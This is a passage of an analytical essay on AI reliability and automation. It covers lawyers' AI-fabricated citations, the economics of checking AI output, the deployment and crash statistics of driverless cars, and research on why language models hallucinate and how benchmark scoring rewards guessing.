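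Lawyers who file invented citations have skipped the quick check of whether each case exists. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware filing that involved three lawyers. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute, and the invented citations reached the judge. Stanford University's internet law center, Stanford CIS, found that the lawyers in a sample of 114 cases overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms, which may have nobody to do a second check.

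Checkers may also have little incentive to be thorough. Vaquill reports a median of $3,000 among American decisions that required a lawyer to pay. If skipping a check saves $200 worth of time and carries a 1 percent risk of such a penalty, the expected fine is only $30. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case can cost much more, but an overworked lawyer facing a deadline may not think about that.

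Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025, but the current figures imply that about 944 decisions date from before 2026, so he apparently added more than 200 of them after the year ended.

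The mistakes may also be getting harder to spot. A federal appeals court said in February that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A checker can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it was misquoted or misdescribed.

### Whether checking holds output to human speed

Skeptics can accept that checked AI is useful and still argue that the time spent checking limits its economic impact. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes without AI. If every AI draft needs 20 minutes of checking and one in ten needs a 60-minute redo, each job takes an average of 26 minutes of human time, so one person can do about 2.3 times as much work. Even if the AI worked instantly and never failed, 20 minutes of checking would limit the gain to a factor of three. A threefold rise in output per worker would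 be enormous by ordinary standards, but better AI could not raise it further unless checking also got faster.

Supporters of this view reply that people don't have to check every draft. Suppose a job takes a person an hour without AI, and checking an AI draft takes 20 minutes. If the AI escalates one draft in ten, and half of those need to be redone, a person spends an average of two minutes checking and three minutes redoing per job, and so can do twelve times as much work as without AI. Some of the unchecked drafts will contain mistakes, so this works only if those mistakes are rare or cheap enough for the firm.

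One person can also supervise many agents. If each agent needs help once an hour and each request takes five minutes, one person can support at most 12 agents, and somewhat fewer in practice because requests sometimes arrive together. If the agents need help a tenth as often, the same person can support up to 120.

On this view, each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) lets one person supervise about ten times as many systems. The gains from reliability therefore come gradually, and a firm can benefit before the AI is reliable enough to work alone. This is the view's main disagreement with skeptics who treat the need for a human as an all-or-nothing barrier.

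One person may not be able to supervise so many agents, however. Someone watching 12 agents won't know in detail what each has been doing. If it takes 30 minutes to understand a problem well enough to help, the limit falls from 12 agents to two. Agents that rarely ask for help may also be working on longer and more complicated jobs, so each request could take more time.

The gain also depends on agents asking for help when they need it. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, and a supervisor with 120 agents has little time to look for its mistakes. Some people also can't delegate the final check. In American courts, for example, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for what it says, whichever tool wrote it.

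### AI as a checker

Software can take over some of the checking. Hicks, who writes for the nonprofit Free Law Project, matches common legal mistakes to the checks that catch them. A free program can find invented citations by comparing them with more than 18 million real ones. Databases called citators show whether a court has overturned a decision. But someone has to read a case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice that the brief concedes a point it should have defended.

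Language models might do some of the careful reading too. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain one mistake each. It flags 80 percent of the documents with mistakes and 5 percent of the good ones, or about 88 in total. A person then reads 88 documents instead of 1,000, and the ten mistakes the AI didn't flag remain.

A second AI reviewer would catch few of those ten if it tended to miss the same kinds of mistakes as the first. A firm can measure what its AI reviewers miss by having a person read a random sample of the documents they passed. In this example, a sample of 300 would contain about three mistakes.

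ScreenTrustCAD tested a way to keep a human check and an AI check independent. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it. This prevents the AI from biasing the first two readings, but it saves no reading time because both radiologists still read every mammogram. A business that uses AI to save labor usually wants the person to start from the AI's draft, which is when automation bias can occur.

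People also find it harder to audit an AI checker when it is better at the work than they are. In breast screening, later diagnoses show which cancers the AI and the radiologists missed. But a lawyer who disagrees with an AI reviewer about the best argument may never find out who was right, in which case the audit measures only how often the two agree.

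## What the delay of driverless cars shows

Driverless cars are the main historical case in this debate. For years, companies said that they were almost ready, but unusual situations on the road kept delaying them. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so both the promises and the doubts can be compared with what happened.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Good demonstrations came long before a usable service. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a car had driven itself on an autobahn at 90 kilometers per hour. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Karpathy told Patel that in about 2014 an early Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close.

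Rodney Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) lists some of the forecasts that followed. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted in 2015 that his cars would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he predicted that in 2020 a million Teslas would be able to drive without anyone paying attention. None of this happened on time. In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, put the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000 (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

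Brooks, a roboticist, correctly predicted that on December 31, 2020, no Tesla taxis would be taking paying members of the public where they wanted to go on ordinary streets without a safety driver. He also correctly rejected a reader's suggestion that the industry would have tens of thousands of driverless vehicles by 2020 or 2021. He explained the delay by saying that "average case performance does not include edge case performance".

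Many companies gave up. Uber sold its driverless unit, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary once valued at $30 billion, had about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023. That October, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended the project in December 2024.

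Marcus said in 2016 that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with rain, snow and anything they hadn't seen before. In August 2023, a week after California let Cruise and Waymo run taxis around the clock throughout San Francisco, he wrote that expanding without a solution for edge cases was "insane". One car had just got stuck in wet concrete, and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their base. Cruise's accident came less than two months later. But Waymo went on to expand with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have.

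| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas that need no attention in 2020 | Wrong |
| Chris Urmson, former head of Google's project, 2019: small driverless services within five years | Right, since Waymo opened one to the public in 2020 |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Wrong, since even Waymo had only about 2,000 in 2025 |
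| Brooks, 2019: no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Right |
| Brooks, 2019: autonomy within 30 to 50 years, but "only in modified geographies" | Too pessimistic so far, since Waymo's cars use ordinary streets |
| Marcus, 2023: expansion without a solution for edge cases will cause accidents | Right about Cruise, but Waymo has reduced injuries |

The skeptics predicted dates better, and the boldest optimists were wrong by years. But the skeptics underestimated how well a service could work within limits its operator chose.

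### Driving as a lower bound on general AI

Brooks also argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, can't arrive before cars can drive themselves anywhere, because such an AI could drive a car. Urmson had said that driverless cars would come onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", so Brooks concluded that general AI must be at least that far away, and probably much further. In talks at the time he gave the year 2300.

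The first step is sound if "general" means able to do everything a person can do. Engineers call a car that can drive under all conditions "Level 5", and none exists yet. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they drive without supervision but only under certain conditions.

The number of years is the weak part, because it doesn't show when the technology will work. In an interview that a reader quoted in reply to Brooks, Urmson said that small services would appear within five years and that the technology would then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". This seems to be an estimate of how long driverless cars will take to spread. Brooks answered that Urmson had meant Level 5, but replacing the cars on the road could take decades even if a perfect driverless car went on sale tomorrow.

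The argument also applies only to an AI that can do everything. Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any car could drive itself in all conditions, so AI does not acquire abilities in order of their difficulty for people. An AI that can't drive through a snowstorm might still transform law, software or scientific research. An economic transformation would have to wait for driverless cars only if it required AI to drive.

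### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. In September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. California's regulator publishes the number of rides in the state. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

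The number of miles its cars have driven without a human driver has grown quickly:

| Through | Driverless miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, at Waymo |
| September 2025 | 127 million | CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) |
| March 2026 | 220 million | Quartz (2026) |
| June 2026 | 271 million | Waymo |

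The last figure covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates in these areas with those of human drivers, counting every crash regardless of who caused it.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
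| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row works out to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the low count could partly be luck. By the usual calculation for rare events, the true average could be as high as nine, which would still be 85 percent below the human figure. The count could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as unknown until then.

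About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Many of the remaining crashes are therefore probably the fault of other drivers, and better driving by Waymo can prevent only some of them.

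Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has not grown with experience. Kusano and colleagues found 85 percent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, compared with 82 percent fewer over 271 million. The cities and methods changed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that Waymo has stayed about as safe while driving 38 times as far in more places. This is useful evidence that the system works outside its original area, but it doesn't show that Waymo is steadily adding nines of reliability.

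### How the comparison with human drivers works

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers takes care, because companies report more of their crashes than people do. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including many minor ones. NHTSA estimates that people don't tell the police about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of crashes that injure someone.

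Waymo deals with this by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It raises the human rate for all injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, but does not adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

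It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Comparing a driverless car with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

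The human figures still include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they don't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful taxi driver. No public data exist for taxi drivers alone. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the five areas get hardly any snow. According to Quartz, analysts also point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

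Waymo's cars also often have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard reports that nearly half of their miles in California are now without a passenger. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95 percent rarer than for human drivers. The newness of Waymo's cars doesn't explain it either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

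The best outside check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

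The results varied widely by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study isn't fully independent, because it uses Waymo's own crash reports and the mileage Waymo chose to publish. But Waymo would struggle to hide many crashes that send people to the hospital, because the police and the other drivers know about them.

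### Remote help and unusual failures

In an unfamiliar situation, such as a blocked street, a Waymo car can send a request for help to a remote worker, who can tell it which lane to use or suggest a path. Karpathy told Patel that companies have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them" rather than really removing them.

The use of remote workers is a fair objection to the claim that the cars need nobody, but it doesn't undermine the crash figures. A car going 40 miles per hour covers about 60 feet a second, so when a child runs into the road there is no time to get remote help. Kusano and colleagues describe the service as having no human driver, "either in the vehicle or remotely". Remote workers mostly help when the car can slow down or stop first. How much they reduce the savings depends on how often the cars need help. A taxi that needs one minute of help in every hour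 of driving still replaces almost all of a driver's work.

Remote help can also fail for many cars at once, as when the ten cars Marcus mentioned lost contact with their base.

Unusual situations still cause mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Two copies of a program can easily make the same unusual mistake within minutes, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do. Waymo then recalled the software by updating every car. It issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children. School buses are common, so unusual situations do not explain every failure.

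However, raw counts of failures can be misleading. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell and most crashes were minor, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### Tesla's service

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in September 2026 with the Cybercab, a car it designed for driverless use. The cars crashed eight times in the first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four of the crashes happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour. The two crashes that injured someone happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

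Without knowing the mileage, nobody can tell whether this is better or worse than human driving. Four slow-speed crashes would be a poor record over 40,000 miles but a good one over 4 million. IIHS notes that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

NHTSA is also deciding whether to investigate further after a petition claimed that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos and reported no crashes. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from federal crash reports that Tesla's crashes have grown faster than its mileage, and counts five interventions by remote operators. Motorhead is a critic of Tesla, and much of the analysis concerns cars with a human driver supervising the software. Those cars have also been driving more in cities,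 where crashes are more common.

So Tesla's record doesn't yet support many firm conclusions. Waymo has shown that one company can run a safe driverless service, but not that every company with a similar product can.

### Why proof of safety takes so long

Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes years of driving to show that even a very safe fleet is safe. If a car has a chance r of a fatal crash in each mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is 3. A company whose cars have driven n miles without a fatal crash can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate per mile is below about 3/n. Lijo applies the same rule to office work.

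In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

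Rates of less severe crashes are much quicker to establish:

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two rates are for the streets that Waymo uses, and the third is for the whole country.

A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail the test. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22 percent chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. If one death occurs, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

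Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, they cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

The death count also depends on which crashes are included. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so its count could include a death like this even though another driver started the crash.

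Software updates are a further problem, because 275 million miles strictly show only that the versions that drove them were safe. Waiting for such proof would take almost a year and a half per update, so in practice a company has to assume that new versions are at least as safe as old ones and support this with tests and simulations. Waymo simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such results come quickly, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is.

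Waiting for proof also causes harm. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that society would prevent more harm by allowing cars slightly safer than human drivers than by waiting years for much safer ones. That supports the view that errors need not reach zero. But regulators and the public may apply a stricter standard. Cruise lost its permits after one serious accident, although nobody had shown that its cars injured more people per mile than human drivers.

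Reliability is much easier to prove for most office work than for driving. A firm can run an AI on 30,000 old invoices in a day and compare its answers with the correct ones. But proof is still difficult when the feared error is very rare. If an agent might delete a company's records once in a million tasks, ruling out that error rate takes about three million tasks without an incident.

### How far driving resembles other work

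Driving is harder to automate than office work. A car has to act immediately, and nobody can undo a collision. A programmer can run an agent's code in a test environment, throw it away and ask for another version, and an accountant can hold a payment until somebody has checked it. Driverless cars are also expensive and need government permission, whereas a company can often start using office software without asking anyone.

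The human standard is also much higher for driving than for typing. On the streets where Waymo operates, people drive about 4.8 million miles for each crash that seriously injures or kills someone, so 99.99998 percent of miles, or between six and seven nines, go by without one. The typists in the studies that Garza and colleagues reviewed reached about two and a half nines per entry. A mile and an entry are different units, but a mile contains many decisions, so measuring reliability per decision would widen the gap.

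The extra reliability that driving requires could account for much of the delay. If each added nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes 20 to 30 months, as Karpathy's account of Tesla implies, four extra nines take about seven to ten years. An AI that only has to be as reliable as a typist could be ready that much sooner. The estimate is rough, but it shows why the history of driverless cars may make the automation of other jobs look further off than it is.

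In other ways driving is the easier case. A driver controls only steering, speed and signals. The goal is nearly the same on every trip, and the rules are mostly written down. Cameras can record millions of people driving correctly, and a crash or a sudden stop shows at once that something went wrong. When the software can't handle a situation, the car can usually pull over.

Many office jobs lack these advantages. A department head may write a budget, calm an angry customer and choose a supplier on the same day, and may not learn for a year that the supplier was a bad choice. Each firm also has its own unwritten habits. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, such habits were one reason AI slowed experienced programmers down. A system that can drive in Phoenix needs some adjustment for Dallas, but the two cities have more in common than a hospital and a law firm do.

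Language models already contain some knowledge of hospitals and law firms, so training them for each new job may take less work than training a car to drive did, as Patel suggested to Karpathy.

The comparison with driving is most useful for office tasks, such as sending large payments or changing a patient's medication, in which an AI acts alone and can do serious, lasting harm. It is much less useful for drafting reports or writing code with good tests. A skeptic who cites driverless cars therefore has to show how much of the economy consists of the first kind of task.

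### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on what counts as the promised product. Google's project took eleven years to produce a driverless service open to the public, about six of them after the ride that impressed Karpathy in about 2014. That small service opened in 2020, so anyone who expected one by 2017 was three years too early. But Musk's forecast of complete autonomy by 2017 is already nine years late if complete autonomy means a car that can drive anywhere.

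If office agents followed the same course, an agent that gives a nearly perfect demonstration today would start working unsupervised, in a few places, in about six years. That would be slow by the standards of the AI industry but quite fast compared with many earlier economic changes.

Most companies that tried to build driverless cars failed or gave up, so looking only at Waymo makes the technology seem easier to build than it was. But the economic impact depends more on the best system than on the average one. If nine companies fail to make a reliable accounting agent and the tenth succeeds, every firm can buy from the tenth.

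### Whether Waymo overcame the long tail

A large fleet often encounters situations that a single driver rarely sees. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo's estimate that 127 million miles equal more than 150 human lifetimes of driving, which is at most about 850,000 miles per lifetime. At 50 million miles every three months, an event that a driver sees once in a lifetime happens to Waymo more than four times a week. Its cars could hardly have so few serious crashes if they usually failed in such situations.

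This is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on neural networks can't be safe in a messy environment. But Waymo only shortened the long tail of rare situations, by choosing where to drive. When the software was uncertain what to do, the cars could stop or request help from a person. Marcus and Brooks doubted that cars could drive everywhere without such help, and no company has yet shown that they can.

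For a business, this distinction often doesn't matter. A passenger who arrives safely has no reason to care that a remote worker chose a lane. Companies could use the same methods elsewhere. An insurer, for example, could let an AI settle ordinary claims, keep it away from unusual policies, and have it pass a claim to a person when it is unsure. Pausing a claim would be safer than stopping a car on a road, where another car may hit it. But the AI would have to recognize when it was unsure, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents still do this poorly on some kinds of tasks.

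The range of conditions in which driverless cars operate is also widening. Waymo opened in September in Denver, where snowy winters will test an objection that Marcus raised in 2016. Freeways are another test, because a car can't safely stop in a fast lane whenever its software can't interpret the situation.

### How slowly a working system spreads

Six years after opening in Phoenix, Waymo still does very little of America's driving. In the five areas that it reports, it drives 50 million miles every three months, or 200 million a year. That is about 0.006 percent of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. Even if Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would need more than seven years to reach 1 percent and almost eleven to reach 10 percent.

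Some of this slowness comes from the need to be reliable. Waymo opens a city in stages, first to people on a waiting list, then to everyone, and often adds freeways later. According to the August entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Dallas took about six months to go from the first stage to the second, and driverless testing on its freeways had not yet begun. If Waymo were certain that its cars could handle everything in a new city, it could skip much of this process.

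Other causes of delay would remain even if the cars never made a mistake. Waymo has to buy vehicles, build places to charge and clean them, and get permission to pick people up at airports. It also pays for empty trips, which earn nothing. Karpathy said in October 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they were not yet economical.

But the pace is picking up. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo opened its service to everyone about six weeks after taking its first riders, according to its October entry in *From the road*. That month it also added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Experience in earlier cities seems to be making it easier to launch in later ones.

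AI agents can spread much faster than driverless taxis because another copy of an agent needs no car or parking space. But a hospital may want to test an agent on its own patients for six months before letting it work alone, even if the agent has worked well at a hundred other hospitals. Agents will spread slowly, for some of the same reasons as driverless taxis, unless employers accept each other's results so that the tests need to happen only once.

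## Whether false statements can be trained away

A driverless car can stop or ask for help when its software can't interpret the street. A language model can similarly answer "I don't know", but models often make up an answer instead. If this tendency is built into language models, as Marcus implies when he says that the same process produces true and false sentences, people will always have to check models' factual claims. If it comes mostly from how models are trained, developers can train it away.

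### Why base models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models make false statements for two reasons, one from each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a base model can learn, but birthdays don't, so it can't work out the birthday of a person it has never read about. The text it imitates states birthdays confidently and rarely includes "I don't know", so the model confidently gives birthdays for unfamiliar people too. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates,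 all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training text has 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. Then about 20 percent of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave, and a base model should get at least about that share of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times.

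An earlier version of this result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer version covers answers to questions and allows for "I don't know". For facts without a pattern, it states that with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With 364 possible wrong dates, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the terms subtracted from s total about 2 percentage points. If 20 percent of the examples contain facts that appear only once, the model must err at least about 18 percent of the time.

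A model can have a low error rate if δ is large. Pretraining keeps δ small because it trains the model to match the text. Post-training can deliberately make it large by teaching the model to say "I don't know" where the text would have given a date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would not be very useful.

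Some false statements have causes other than guessing about unfamiliar facts. In ten tries, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that reasons at length before answering, avoided this error by spelling the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. They may be confident about these falsehoods, in which case learning to decline when unsure won't help.

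### How tests reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent confident scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points on average, and declining is better.

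Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to produce a model that guesses. The researchers argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the main tests still favor guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50 percent and nine points at 90 percent.

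The formula and the break-even rule for unreviewed use both give a 99 percent threshold for a firm that saves $20 per task and loses $2,000 per error. A model trained to answer at 50 percent confidence would cost this firm a lot of money, but a 99 percent threshold would make the model irritating to use for brainstorming. This is a good reason to state the threshold in the question instead of training one level of caution into the model.

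The account of post-training is an argument about incentives. It would be stronger if an experiment showed that changing only the scoring reduced hallucinations.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers have offered proofs that no training can eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answers and the "ground truth", a rule that gives the right answer to every question. They prove that for any collection of models a computer could list one by one, there is a ground truth on which every model in the collection hallucinates. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), they also prove that each model does so on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

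Proofs of this type assign a number to each model and each question. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong infinitely often.

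The result is correct but has little bearing on practical reliability. The proof uses a ground truth constructed so that the models fail, and the facts customers ask about need not resemble it. The argument also applies to any computer program that answers questions, including tax software that people rely on.

A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. If it failed only on questions more than a million words long, it would fail on infinitely many, but hardly any customer would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of argument in its title.

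A model may also decline to answer. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is something else. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that any model will fail on some questions, but counts a failure as a hallucination only when the model still gives an answer. On that definition, the proof shows only that no model can answer everything correctly.

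*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys several more arguments. One shows that a model able to detect all its own hallucinations could also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. But a detector that works in nearly every case that comes up would be enough for most businesses, and it could treat the rest as doubtful.

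The work on base models also depends on definitions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework of the 2023 paper, a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it says anything that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, so any correct new discovery would count as a hallucination.

### How often models guess

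The theorems don't determine the actual rate of false statements. The most widely reported measurements come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models have to answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools.

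Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined. The rate therefore measures how often the model guessed on those questions, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false.

Suppose one model gets 99 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on the last. Its "hallucination rate" is 100 percent, although only 1 percent of its answers are false. Another model gets 10 right and 9 wrong, and declines the other 81. Its rate is 10 percent, but 9 of its 19 answers, or 47 percent, are false.

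In the fall of 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. For the last three, the published scores also show what happens on 100 questions:

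| Model | "Hallucination rate" | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Share of full answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The 65 right answers for Opus 5.5 are derived from its net score of 48, which is right answers minus wrong ones. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis says only that its accuracy is second to that of Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra got 68 percent right, as the earlier leader Claude Fable 5.1 did, it would be wrong on about 19 questions in 100, and about 22 percent of the answers it gave would be false.

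These are hard questions, and the firm removed many of the easy ones in October. A model's answers to ordinary questions should be false much less often.

### The trend since 2025

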